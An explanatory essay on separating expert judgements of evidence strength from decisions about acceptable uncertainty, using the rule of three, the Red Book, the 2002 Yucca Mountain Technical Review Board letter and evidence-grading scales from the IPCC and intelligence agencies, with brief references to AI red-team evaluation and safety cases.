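# Technical confidence and acceptable uncertainty in safety evidence: how expert reviewers and decision-makers divide the work

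## How good the evidence is, and how much doubt to accept

Before a reactor starts up, a drug goes on sale or a company releases an AI model, somebody usually has to show that it is safe. The data, models, tests and reasoning behind such a claim are its *technical basis*. Experts judge how strongly that basis supports the claim, and their judgement is called *technical confidence*. Somebody must also judge the *acceptability of uncertainty*, which means deciding whether the remaining doubt is small enough to go ahead, given what is at stake. Expert bodies often grade the evidence and leave the decision about doubt to officials, legislators or executives. The US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board did this in 2002 for a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

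Judging how good the evidence is and deciding how much doubt to accept are both different from estimating how large the risk is. Two engineers may each put a valve's failure rate at one in a thousand, but the one who tested many thousands of valves has better evidence than the one who guessed from a similar part. A risk can also be large, well established and still acceptable. For example, a patient with no better option may choose an operation that kills one person in fifty, a rate based on thousands of recorded cases. A safety claim therefore raises three questions: how large the risk is, how well the technical basis supports that estimate, and whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

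### Thirty clean tests and three thousand

Suppose testers run one system 30 times and another 3,000 times, in independent tests, and neither fails. The observed failure rate is zero for both, but hardly anyone would trust them equally.

If the true chance of failure in each test is p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. When all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the one-sided bound that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. The bound is 9.5% for 30 tests and just under 0.1% for 3,000.

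The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single complication. It gives 10% for the 30 tests and 0.1% for the 3,000. The 30 tests therefore cannot rule out one failure in every ten uses, while the 3,000 make a rate much worse than one in a thousand hard to believe.

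The bound accounts only for the doubt that comes from running a limited number of tests, not for the possibility that a failure went unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds two conditions for tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. The test inputs have to resemble those the model will receive in use, and a pass has to reflect a lasting property of the model rather than something it learned in order to pass. Passing three thousand near-copies of one easy test may justify little more confidence than passing thirty.

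A clean record is also weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur works this out for AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. Someone who initially thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% should, after 520 harmless answers, give the higher rate only about a 7% chance. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

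This arithmetic doesn't settle whether to proceed. A 0.1% failure rate might be a nuisance in a machine that its owner runs once a month. In a service with a million uses a day, it would mean a thousand failures daily, and the decision would depend on what each failure does and what people would use instead. Statistical methods for deciding when to stop testing don't settle it either. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method in which testers keep drawing inputs until a running upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure drops below a threshold. The method limits the probability of stopping too early, but someone has to choose the threshold.

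It is also not always prudent to treat the upper bound as the risk itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% bounds adopted out of caution may backfire in later decision calculations. For example, a hospital might use 10%, the upper bound from 30 cases without harm, as the risk of a new operation. If it compared that figure with the risk of an old operation known to harm 2% of patients, it would reject the new one mainly because it was new.

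### The claimant, the reviewer and the decision-maker

This work involves three roles, and one organisation can hold two or all of them. The first party, such as a manufacturer, developer or licence applicant, makes the safety claim and produces the technical basis for it. A *reviewer* assesses that basis without having produced it. A *decision-maker* has the authority to approve, refuse or delay. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg described how American reactor licensing filled these roles. A company applied to build a reactor, the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission scrutinised the application, and a licensing board had to find "reasonable assurance" that public health and safety would be protected.

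In many industries the claimant presents a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and list car-making, healthcare and high-rise building among its later users. The British defence definition they quote ties the case to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a good case for one use does not show that the system is safe for another. They also want the case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. A document written at the end to justify a finished product risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety".

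Calling a system "safe enough" involves two judgements: what standard it should meet, and whether it meets that standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes a definition from the International AI Safety Report that assigns these judgements to different parties. The regulator sets maximum risk thresholds, and the developer argues that its product stays within them. The decision-maker will still face some doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that some uncertainty remains in a typical safety case even when many of its elements are well supported.

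### Questions that science can pose but not answer

Weinberg's essay supplied one of the main ideas behind this division of work. He argued that many public disputes about technology depend on questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. He called these questions *trans-scientific*.

His best-known example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Accepting 60% confidence would reduce the number to 195 million, which is also impractical.

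Catastrophic reactor accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of components to estimate a rate such as one accident in ten million reactor-years, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail. Weinberg imagined testing the estimate by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, but even then we would expect only one accident. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million reactor-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is no higher than the estimate.

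Weinberg also called questions of value trans-scientific, but for a different reason. Testing more mice could in principle settle the radiation question, but no experiment could settle what is worth having. The supersonic passenger aircraft, then controversial, raised scientific, trans-scientific and political questions. Weinberg thought science had settled that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. He considered the effect of engine exhaust on the ozone layer partly scientific and partly trans-scientific, so he thought formal hearings with opposing experts might help. Whether to build the aircraft was a political question. He believed scientists had a special duty in such debates to make clear where science ends, and complained that those on both sides of the radiation dispute had been unwilling to do so.

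A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. This matters in practice because a decision-maker facing a gap in current knowledge can pay for more research and wait, but waiting does not help with a choice of values. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* gives an example of such a choice. A scientific committee had agreed on a radiation dose below which nobody could demonstrate harm. One might set the permitted level at a tenth of that dose for safety, but the factor of ten "cannot be adjudicated on scientific grounds". Ten is often chosen by tradition, with little other justification.

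### What the Red Book recommended

American regulators took up a similar distinction after Congress asked for a study of how federal agencies assessed cancer-causing chemicals and other health hazards. The resulting study was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. One of the main proposals its committee had to consider was to take the scientific work away from the agencies that wrote the rules.

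The committee first defined its terms, in a chapter titled *The Nature of Risk Assessment*. *Risk assessment* characterises the possible harm to health from human exposure to environmental hazards. It identifies the hazard, relates dose to response, estimates exposure, and combines these into a statement of the risk and its uncertainties. *Risk management* compares regulatory options and chooses among them. It draws on political, social, economic and engineering information, and requires value judgements on matters such as "the acceptability of risk". Of the three questions above, assessment therefore covers the size of the risk and the support for the estimate, and management covers whether the risk is acceptable.

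The first of the committee's ten *Recommendations* was that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities. The committee put the scientific findings and policy judgements embodied in risk assessments on one side, and the considerations that shape the choice of regulation on the other, so its line did not separate science from policy. Assessors often have to choose among several scientifically plausible assumptions, for instance when they extrapolate from large doses in rats to small doses in people, and the committee accepted that no assessment could be wholly free of policy. It wanted to keep the particular decision at hand, including considerations such as the cost of banning a particular chemical, from influencing the assessment.

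Two further recommendations helped put the distinction into practice. Before deciding whether to regulate a substance, an agency should prepare a detailed written risk assessment and make it public. An independent panel of scientists should review that assessment before any major action or major decision not to act. The agency would not have to accept the panel's criticisms, but it should answer the important ones in public.

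The committee declined to recommend separate institutions. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that management's influence on assessment depended on how separate the two staffs were. Separation would also hinder communication between them. Assessors need to know which options are under consideration so that they can calculate the exposures each would produce, and officials need to hear from assessors how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on assumptions. The committee thought communication would suffer most if the assessors left the agency altogether, as proposed in a House bill, H.R. 638, and it expected disruption for uncertain gain. It saw the basic problem as sparse and uncertain knowledge, and reorganisation would not produce any data.

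The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) endorsed the distinction in 1984, according to EPA (2015), and came to group the staff involved into assessors and managers. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) found that the EPA's assessors still tended to give managers single figures with little or no account of the uncertainty. It was the managers' job to choose the degree of *conservatism*, meaning how pessimistic an assumption to adopt for the sake of a safety margin, but without that account they might not know how cautious their choice was.

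### Reasons for dividing the work

*What to Do When the Experts Disagree* (Stoto, 1982) argues that engineers and scientists are better than other people at saying how safe a facility is, but no better at deciding whether it is safe enough. Stoto studied three risk assessments of a proposed liquefied natural gas terminal at Point Conception in California. Two of them needed the chance that a person enveloped by a gas cloud would ignite it. There were no hard data, and one team used 0.0025 while the other used 0.1. All three assessments modeled how the gas would spread, using the same data on small spills, but two found that it drifted further in lighter winds and the third found the opposite. Specialists are needed to discover such problems and judge how much they weaken an estimate, but their training gives them no special standing on how much risk of death people living nearby should bear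 for a supply of gas.

Accountability is another reason to leave the decision to officials. The National Academies committee made its review panels advisory because an agency has to explain what its decisions rest on and must keep the power to make them. Congress and the courts can also check a written assessment. If the experts' finding became the decision, an official could present a choice about acceptable harm as a technical result, and the public would have nobody to hold responsible for it.

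The remaining argument concerns the reviewers' independence. Experts like to please their clients, as Stoto remarks, and wide uncertainty makes it easy to slant an analysis. At Point Conception the most important estimate was the probability of a ship collision, and the company's consultants put it well below the federal energy regulator's figure. That is not proof of bias, since a comparison of the three studies on several specific issues found none consistently more cautious than the others. But the Red Book committee warned that if people merely believe that economic or political aims have influenced an assessment, it loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy. In a 1983 remark quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991), William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, insisted that risk assessment rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only".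 That is a stricter standard than the committee thought attainable, and critics of the division doubt that assessors can keep value judgements out at all. The case for protecting reviewers does not depend on meeting that standard, because a reviewer who does not have to approve or refuse the project can call the evidence weak without stopping the project, or call it strong without vouching for everything that follows.

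## The Yucca Mountain review of 2002

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the US federal government responsible for burying the country's spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. In 1987 Congress amended the act, leaving the government only one site to consider, Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The amendments also created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which was to judge the scientific validity of the Department of Energy's work on the project but had no power to approve or refuse anything.

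The law gave the Board eleven part-time members, all eminent scientists or engineers, whom the President appointed from a list prepared by the National Academy of Sciences. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2002) explained in an attachment to its letter on Yucca Mountain that Congress wanted the department to have the Board's advice before making decisions, but did not require the department to follow it. The chairman in 2002 was Jared Cohon, a specialist in water-resource systems and president of Carnegie Mellon University.

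Officials and legislators would decide in stages, which Senator Jeff Bingaman described at the start of the hearings published in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Yucca Mountain Repository Development* (2002). The Secretary of Energy had to determine whether the site was suitable and could then recommend it to the President, who could recommend it to Congress. The governor of Nevada could veto the choice, and both houses of Congress together could override the veto. The Department of Energy would then apply for a licence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that regulates civilian nuclear facilities. An outside review was more useful because the Secretary ran the department making the safety claim and was also the first person to rule on it.

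### Fifty models and ten thousand years

The department planned to seal the waste in metal packages and place them in tunnels about 1,000 feet below the surface and 800 feet above the groundwater. The Environmental Protection Agency's safety standard required that, for 10,000 years, the repository expose a person living about 18 kilometres away to no more than 15 millirems of radiation a year, assuming habits that put that person among the more exposed local residents.

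Nobody could measure a dose that far ahead, so the department calculated it. A calculated prediction of how a system will behave is called a *performance estimate*. The department's estimates came from a computer model called the *total system performance assessment*, which combined about 50 models and submodels and used about 1,000 parameters. Some parts of the model estimated how much water would seep through the rock into the tunnels and how hot and damp the tunnels would become. Others estimated how the packages would corrode, how the waste inside them would break down, and how radioactive material would move down to the water table, south through the groundwater, and into the food and drink of the people living there. An error in an early step could affect the results of every later step.

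The Board distinguished two kinds of doubt about such a model. Modellers may know which process is at work but have too few measurements to set a parameter's value, or they may not understand the process well enough to know whether they have described it correctly. The Board considered the second kind especially important and difficult to deal with. It saw no fully satisfactory way to check the results over the periods involved. The model's parts were also linked in such complicated ways that often the only way to learn the effect of changing one was to rerun the calculation.

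### How the Board arrived at a grade

The review had three stages. In the first, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board divided the department's analysis into eleven parts. Ten covered the movement of water and waste from the rock above the tunnels to the human diet, and the eleventh covered earthquakes and volcanic activity.

Members asked the same ten questions about each part. They asked whether the models had a sound basis and whether the department had gathered enough data by suitable methods, justified its assumptions, tested its predictions, looked for data that might contradict its interpretation, and considered alternative models. They also asked whether there was a valid scientific basis for extrapolating over long times and distances, how uncertainty and conservatism were treated, whether the designs could be built, and whether evidence from outside the performance assessment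 supported its results.

Members found strengths and weaknesses in every part. The department had good data on earthquakes and a thorough analysis of how likely a volcanic eruption was, but an incomplete understanding of what would happen if molten rock entered the repository. It knew the average permeability of the main rock layers but had a poor understanding of the faults that cut through them.

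The groundwater work was relatively well supported. The department had calculated how long radioactive material would take to travel to a point 18 kilometres south of the site if chemical reactions neither sped it up nor held it back. About 10% would arrive within 2,000 years and 90% within 30,000. Radiocarbon dating gave groundwater from roughly the same distance an average age of 6,000 to 10,000 years. These dates reflected thousands of years of actual flow, so they offered a check that did not depend on the model. The Board called the travel times technically credible, but warned against applying them to every radioactive element. There was evidence from the Nevada Test Site that tiny particles called colloids had carried plutonium from underground bomb tests rapidly through the groundwater.

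The second stage covered four priorities that the Board had given the department in January 2001, a year before the letter. The Board had called them essential elements of any recommendation of the site.

| Priority | The Board's view in January 2002 |
|---|---|
| Quantify the uncertainties and conservatisms in the performance assessment | Incomplete, but with real and important progress |
| Understand the basic processes that determine how fast the waste packages corrode | Significant progress, but the work should continue well beyond any approval of the site |
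| Compare the existing high-temperature design with a low-temperature one | Some conceptual studies, but no full comparison, which was still needed |
| Develop evidence that does not depend on the performance assessment | Incomplete, but heading in the right direction |

In the third stage, members discussed how to combine all this and agreed on an overall grade, using a scale of weak, moderate and strong. They described no formula and published no grades for the eleven individual parts. They attributed the overall grade mainly to two of the ten questions, the soundness of the models and the sufficiency of the data. The attachment therefore shows what troubled the Board, but not how much each weakness counted.

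### The corrosion of Alloy 22

The waste packages show how a detailed calculation can have a weak basis. Each was to have a 2-centimetre-thick outer shell of Alloy 22, a mixture of nickel, chromium, molybdenum and tungsten. This metal normally grows a very thin film, the *passive layer*, which greatly slows corrosion. The department's models predicted that corrosion would not penetrate the shell for at least 10,000 years, and perhaps for more than a million.

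The Board pointed out that engineers had only a few decades of experience with Alloy 22 and similar metals, and about a century with any alloy protected by a passive film. Even the shorter prediction covered a period about a hundred times longer than that. Engineers can sometimes narrow such a gap with an *analogue*, an old natural or man-made object that has survived in comparable conditions. The candidates included metallic meteorites and metal found in a rock called josephinite, but nobody had confirmed that either was a suitable match. The predictions therefore had to rely on extrapolation from theory, which the Board considered very limited.

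The repository's design made the problem worse. Radioactive waste gives off heat, and in the department's base-case design the package surfaces would be above boiling point for the first 1,000 to 2,000 years after closure, possibly peaking at 165 °C. Pure water boils at about 96 °C at that elevation, but some salts draw moisture from the air and dissolve in it, and the department's research had recently shown that this could keep liquid water on the metal even at 165 °C. The department had extensive data on corrosion in relevant solutions up to 90 °C, very little between 90 and 120 °C, and essentially none above 120 °C.

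It also did not know what the solutions on the hot packages would contain. The Board was particularly concerned about brines with far more chloride than protective substances such as nitrate, because there were signs that these might corrode the metal unacceptably fast. It called the lack of knowledge about high temperatures a critical technical weakness. The Board was not predicting that the packages would fail, since the missing measurements might have been favorable.

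Other barriers could in principle have made up for a doubtful waste package. The department's main contractor had tested this by weakening or removing selected barriers in the model, one at a time. The calculated dose stayed within the legal limit in every case except the loss of the waste package. The package was therefore the barrier that mattered most to the result, and the data on it were very thin. Later calculations suggested that some neglected barriers, notably the low solubility of certain radioactive elements, might provide an important backup. The Board had also asked the department to start with few barriers and add them one by one to see what each contributed, but the department had never done this systematically.

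A cooler repository would have avoided some of the uncertainty. By placing the packages farther apart, the department could have kept their surfaces below about 85 °C, where it already had data. Board members thought a package life of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of years was "not out of the question" in these conditions, as long as research continued and found no major surprises. They did not extend this cautious support to the high-temperature design.

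### The wording of the letter

The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board wrote to the Secretary of Energy and the leaders of both houses of Congress on 24 January 2002. The letter's best-known sentence described the technical basis for the Department of Energy's performance estimates as "weak to moderate at this time". This grade applied to the estimates and the work behind them. A good site can be poorly measured, and further work could improve the grade without any change in the mountain.

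The Board said it had "limited confidence" in the current estimates because of gaps in data and basic understanding. It added that this was not an assessment of its confidence in the site. It also reported that none of the technical or scientific problems it had found was enough, taken alone, to rule the site out.

The value of that last finding depended on how thoroughly anyone had looked for problems, as with a medical trial that records no harms. Nobody had yet collected the high-temperature corrosion data that might have revealed a serious problem with the packages.

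The Board did not judge whether the site should be recommended or approved. Those decisions involved public policy and a view of how much technical certainty was necessary at each stage, both of which were outside its mandate. The Board wrote that no repository site could ever be free of uncertainty and that "policy-makers will decide how much scientific uncertainty is acceptable".

In one respect the Board came closer to judging the decision than this suggests. It had told the department that a full comparison of the two designs was essential to any site recommendation, and it now reported that no such comparison existed. The Board did not conclude that a recommendation would be premature, though a reader easily could. It listed what the department should do if policy-makers approved the site, including further research, monitoring before and after the waste went in, and a plan for changing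 or stopping the project if something unforeseen happened.

### The Secretary's recommendation

On 11 December 2001 the Board told Spencer Abraham, the Secretary of Energy, that it would comment within a few weeks. On 10 January, before the letter arrived, he notified Nevada that he intended to recommend the site. He had the letter by the time he made the formal recommendation to President George W. Bush on 14 February. His department was also already familiar with its main criticisms, since the Board had objected to the uncertainties of the high-temperature design in August 2000. Still, the Board's overall grade came late, because its advice was supposed to precede decisions.

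Bush recommended the site to Congress the next day, and Governor Kenny Guinn issued Nevada's veto on 8 April. *Congressional Votes Imminent on Yucca Mountain* (2002), from the American Institute of Physics' science-policy news service, reported both sides' views, neither of which matches the Board's grade. Abraham believed that the department's studies and modelling "clearly demonstrate" that a repository could meet the safety standards. Guinn called the project the product of "extremely bad science", bad law and bad policy.

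In a statement on the House resolution, the White House Office of Management and Budget called Yucca Mountain the "scientifically-deemed safe location" for the waste and cited 24 years of evidence gathered at a cost of more than $4 billion. These figures show how much work the department had done, and the Board had called the programme impressive and wide-ranging. But the research had produced almost no corrosion data for the hottest conditions the packages might face.

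Abraham also thought a repository would serve the national interest. He told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 16 May that he had considered this after satisfying himself that the site was suitable. He thought a repository would support nuclear power, take spent fuel from the navy's reactors, help the country carry out an agreement with Russia on surplus plutonium, and gather scattered waste in one secure place. These benefits might justify going ahead despite some doubt, but Abraham told the senators that the "soundness of this project is established". By presenting the science as settled, he made it hard to see how much doubt he was asking them to accept.

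### Which sentences each side used

At the end of his testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 April, Cohon complained that people had drawn from the letter the points that supported their own case (Cohon, 2002, *Testimony of Dr. Jared Cohon*). He said that individual statements taken out of context could confuse policy-makers and the public, and he urged those making the decision to read the whole letter, which was only three pages long.

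He also explained the sentence about disqualifying factors. He told the subcommittee that the absence of any known factor that would automatically eliminate the site was necessary for discussing its suitability, but "not necessarily sufficient" to settle the matter. Five weeks later, he was firmer before the Senate committee. In *Testimony of Dr. Jared L. Cohen*, Cohon (2002) called the finding a minimum threshold, necessary but not by itself sufficient for a positive determination.

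According to the Senate testimony, the Board's view of the technical basis would probably improve if the department carried out all the Board's recommendations and found no surprises. But the predicted performance of the repository might turn out better or worse. For instance, more corrosion tests could give the department strong evidence that the packages would last, or equally strong evidence that they would not.

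Opponents of the site cited the grade. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, wrote in a statement to the Senate committee that the Board had found the technical basis "for Yucca Mountain" weak to moderate. The Board had graded the Energy Department's performance estimates and had expressly declined to judge the site. Reid also left out its finding that no individual factor ruled the site out. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, was more exact. *Yucca Mountain*, on the League's scorecard of senators' votes, applied the grade to the department's performance estimates.

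Bingaman, a Democrat from New Mexico who chaired the committee and had introduced the Senate resolution to override Nevada's veto, asked Cohon about the other half of the letter. He wanted to know whether it was fair to say that the department had yet to make a convincing case, but that the Board had found nothing that would justify ending the project. Cohon replied that this was "not unfair", but he could not give a clear yes. The Board had written about the strength of the case and its confidence in the estimates, and had not used the word "convincing". No single factor ruled out the site, but policy-makers might decide that a combination of factors did. Bingaman's wording would have turned the Board's technical finding into advice on how to vote, and Cohon left that decision to the senators.

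Bingaman then brought up a second review, by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. By his account, its panel wanted the department to do more to increase confidence in the performance assessment, but found an adequate basis for the site recommendation. Cohon thought the two reviews agreed more than the question implied, because both groups of reviewers considered this kind of model an appropriate tool. He saw the strength of the results as a separate matter, and was not sure the panel had addressed whether they were strong enough to support a decision. The word "adequate" may explain some of the apparent disagreement. Calling a basis adequate means judging both the evidence and what the decision requires, so two panels could see the same strengths and weaknesses and still give verdicts that sound different.

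### What better evidence would cost

Gary Jones of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that by 4 March 2002 the department had satisfactorily completed 38 of its 293 agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to collect more data or improve its analysis. Many of the agreements concerned the waste packages, the rock or the models, much as the Board's criticisms did. Abraham replied in writing that none of the outstanding items was a "showstopper". The law required a licence application within 90 days of final approval, but the department was aiming for December 2004, which Cohon called ambitious, and its contractor had estimated January 2006.

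Robert Card, the department's Under Secretary, acknowledged that the cooler design, which might raise the Board's confidence, would cost more than the existing one. He doubted, though, that the total would have to exceed the current estimate of $56 billion. John Ensign, Nevada's Republican senator, raised the possibility of keeping the waste above ground for 40 or 50 years. It would lose much of its heat in that time, and the department could then keep the tunnels cool without spreading the packages so far apart. Cohon agreed. But waiting would leave the waste at 131 temporary sites for decades longer, so anyone choosing between the designs also had to decide how much money and delay to accept for the extra confidence.

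Near the end of the hearing, Card asked what evidence the Senate would want before making "such a momentous decision". He meant the decision whether to abandon the project because of its cost or schedule, but senators faced the same question about its safety. Bingaman invited further comments, received none, and closed the hearing.

### Passing the question to the Commission

Supporters of the resolution generally argued that senators did not have to judge the science. Bingaman told the committee at its first hearing that "it is not our job to substitute our judgment for the Commission's", because senators lacked the expertise and some of the information they would need. He wanted them to decide only whether the Secretary had a strong enough case to apply for a licence, or whether Nevada had found weaknesses serious enough to end the programme. Card similarly described a "yes" vote as letting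 the Commission rule on safety and a "no" vote as stopping the project.

In the Senate debate on 9 July (Congressional Record, 2002), Larry Craig of Idaho said the coming vote was on whether to let the process go forward. Frank Murkowski of Alaska called senators generalists and proposed leaving matters such as transport to agency experts.

AIP's *Yucca Mountain Pros and Cons Aired in Series of Senate Hearings* (2002) reported that the Commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, also took no position on the site and knew of nothing that would prevent Congress from deciding either way. The Board had left policy-makers to decide whether the uncertainty was acceptable. Many of them were now leaving the technical questions to the Commission, which would not consider those questions until it had an application.

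There was a reasonable argument for proceeding this way. After a "yes" vote, the Commission could still refuse a licence under a legal test that required a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the safety standards. A "no" vote, as Craig had warned the committee in May, would end the investigation and send the country back to where it had started decades before. It therefore made sense to accept more doubt at the vote than at licensing. The Board had written that the necessary degree of certainty might depend on the stage of the decision.

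But that argument is a judgement about acceptable uncertainty, and Congress did more than forward an application. The U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution* (2002) states that the site "hereby is approved". It removed Nevada's veto, and the procedure did not return the question to Congress once the missing data were available.

Mark Dayton of Minnesota made a related objection in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record. Since the 1982 law allowed only 90 days between approval and the licence application, he argued, Congress must have been meant to vote after the testing and design work had finished. With the application still at least two years away, senators could say little more than whether the project looked all right. Reid had made a more specific technical criticism on 20 June, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record's *Yucca Mountain* (2002). He said the law had called for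 a site whose geology would contain the waste, and the department had turned to man-made containers when Yucca Mountain's geology could not. The Board had confirmed that the estimates relied heavily on engineered parts, but it had not concluded that the geology had failed.

AIP's *Senate Vote Allows Yucca Mountain Project to Proceed* (2002) excerpts speeches by other senators, who disagreed about how much the doubts mattered. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, said it was "simply not true" that science supported building the repository. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin thought Yucca Mountain might be the right site but did not think this was the time to approve it. Bingaman admitted that opponents had raised questions nobody had yet answered adequately, and believed the Commission was the best body to answer them. Herb Kohl, also of Wisconsin, came closer to answering the question the Board had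 left to policy-makers. He conceded that science might not yet be able to prove the site safe for tens of thousands of years, but judged it certainly safer than leaving the waste at 132 places never designed to hold it permanently.

The House passed its resolution in May by 306 to 117. The Senate's procedural vote on 9 July was 60 to 39, with 45 Republicans and 15 Democrats in favour. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Nevada Nuclear Waste Site* reported that the Senate then approved the plan itself by voice vote. Bush signed the measure on 23 July. In the Department of Energy's *Abraham Praises U.S. Senate Approval of Yucca Mountain* (2002), the Secretary welcomed the Senate's approval as recognition that the Commission's independent experts "deserve the right to review" the department's 24 years of study.

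### What became of the project

In October 2003 the Board warned that localised corrosion, which eats into small areas of the metal, would probably begin on the packages during the first thousand years after the repository closed. It was concerned that hot, chloride-rich brines would form as salts in the dust absorbed moisture. The department and other researchers presented new evidence in May 2004, and that July the Board concluded that this kind of corrosion was unlikely during the hottest period, because the calcium chloride brines that would cause it probably would not form. Cohon had warned that more research might make the predicted performance look better or worse, and in little more than two years new evidence had made it look worse and then better.

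Also in July 2004, a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year limit in the safety standard. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to base the standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences, and the Academy had recommended looking as far ahead as the time of greatest risk. In 2008 the agency extended the standard to a million years, so the department would have to account for the behaviour of its packages over that whole period.

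The department submitted its licence application in June 2008, nearly six years after Congress approved the site. The Obama administration then decided against Yucca Mountain, tried to withdraw the application in 2010 and stopped seeking money for the project. A Commission licensing board refused the withdrawal, but the Commission suspended the proceedings in 2011 as funds ran short. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Commission to resume work with its remaining money.

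The Commission's staff completed their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that the proposed repository met the requirements for safety after closure, including those for the long-term performance of the waste packages. But they advised against authorising construction because the department had not obtained the land and water rights it needed. The evaluation was not a licensing decision, and the Commission still had to hold hearings on hundreds of objections from Nevada and others.

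Donald Trump's first administration asked Congress for money to restart licensing, but Congress did not provide it. As of 2026 the mountain holds no nuclear waste, and the Commission has neither granted a licence nor ruled on the technical questions that senators left to it in 2002.

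## Scales for grading the strength of evidence

The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board rated the Yucca Mountain evidence as weak, moderate or strong, but published no rule for turning its findings into a grade. Bodies that routinely grade evidence have written down such rules. These bodies include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the US intelligence agencies, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the many medical organisations that use a system called GRADE. The first three stop at a statement about the evidence or the risk. GRADE also has rules for making a recommendation, which brings it much closer to the decision.

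### Evidence, agreement and likelihood in climate reports

The IPCC is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change for 195 governments. Its authors evaluate each key finding using the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). They first judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and rate it as limited, medium or robust. Theory, measurements, models and an understanding of the mechanism all count as evidence, which is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. The authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high.

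Author teams use these two ratings to assign the finding a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and teams can assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. They have to explain their choice in the chapter, in what the note calls a traceable account. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the two ratings without a confidence level.

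The separate ratings for evidence and agreement can be more informative than the overall confidence level. Three small studies that agree are limited evidence with high agreement, while fifty good studies that conflict are robust evidence with low agreement. Both might be rated medium confidence. More studies would help in the first case, but in the second somebody needs to work out why the existing ones conflict.

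Likelihood is a separate scale from confidence and expresses the probability of an outcome. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. After ten thousand tosses of a coin, for example, we can be very confident that the chance of heads is about one half, but we still can't predict the next toss. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to read confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

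Authors should normally give an event a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and they need not then state the confidence. A reader who doesn't know this rule could mistake "likely" on its own for a guess. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, studied how authors used the scales in three IPCC special reports. He notes earlier criticism that authors had applied the scales inconsistently, and that the distinctions between the terms for evidence and agreement, for confidence and for likelihood remained unclear.

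Teams tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest in their guidance that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts. They also ask authors to report what they can about unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, since a government may care more about a 5% chance of disaster than about the most probable result.

No level of confidence obliges a government to act. A coastal city might reasonably strengthen its flood defences on a medium-confidence finding but wait for better evidence before moving a power station. However, the officials who will decide on climate policy help to choose how the summary of an IPCC report presents its findings. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Background material* for an IPCC workshop that scientists make the confidence judgements, but governments negotiate each report's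 Summary for Policymakers line by line before approving it.

### Why intelligence analysts separate the two

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, gives American intelligence analysts seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, usually as low, moderate or high. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence refers to the analyst's grounds for the judgement rather than to the event whose likelihood is being judged.

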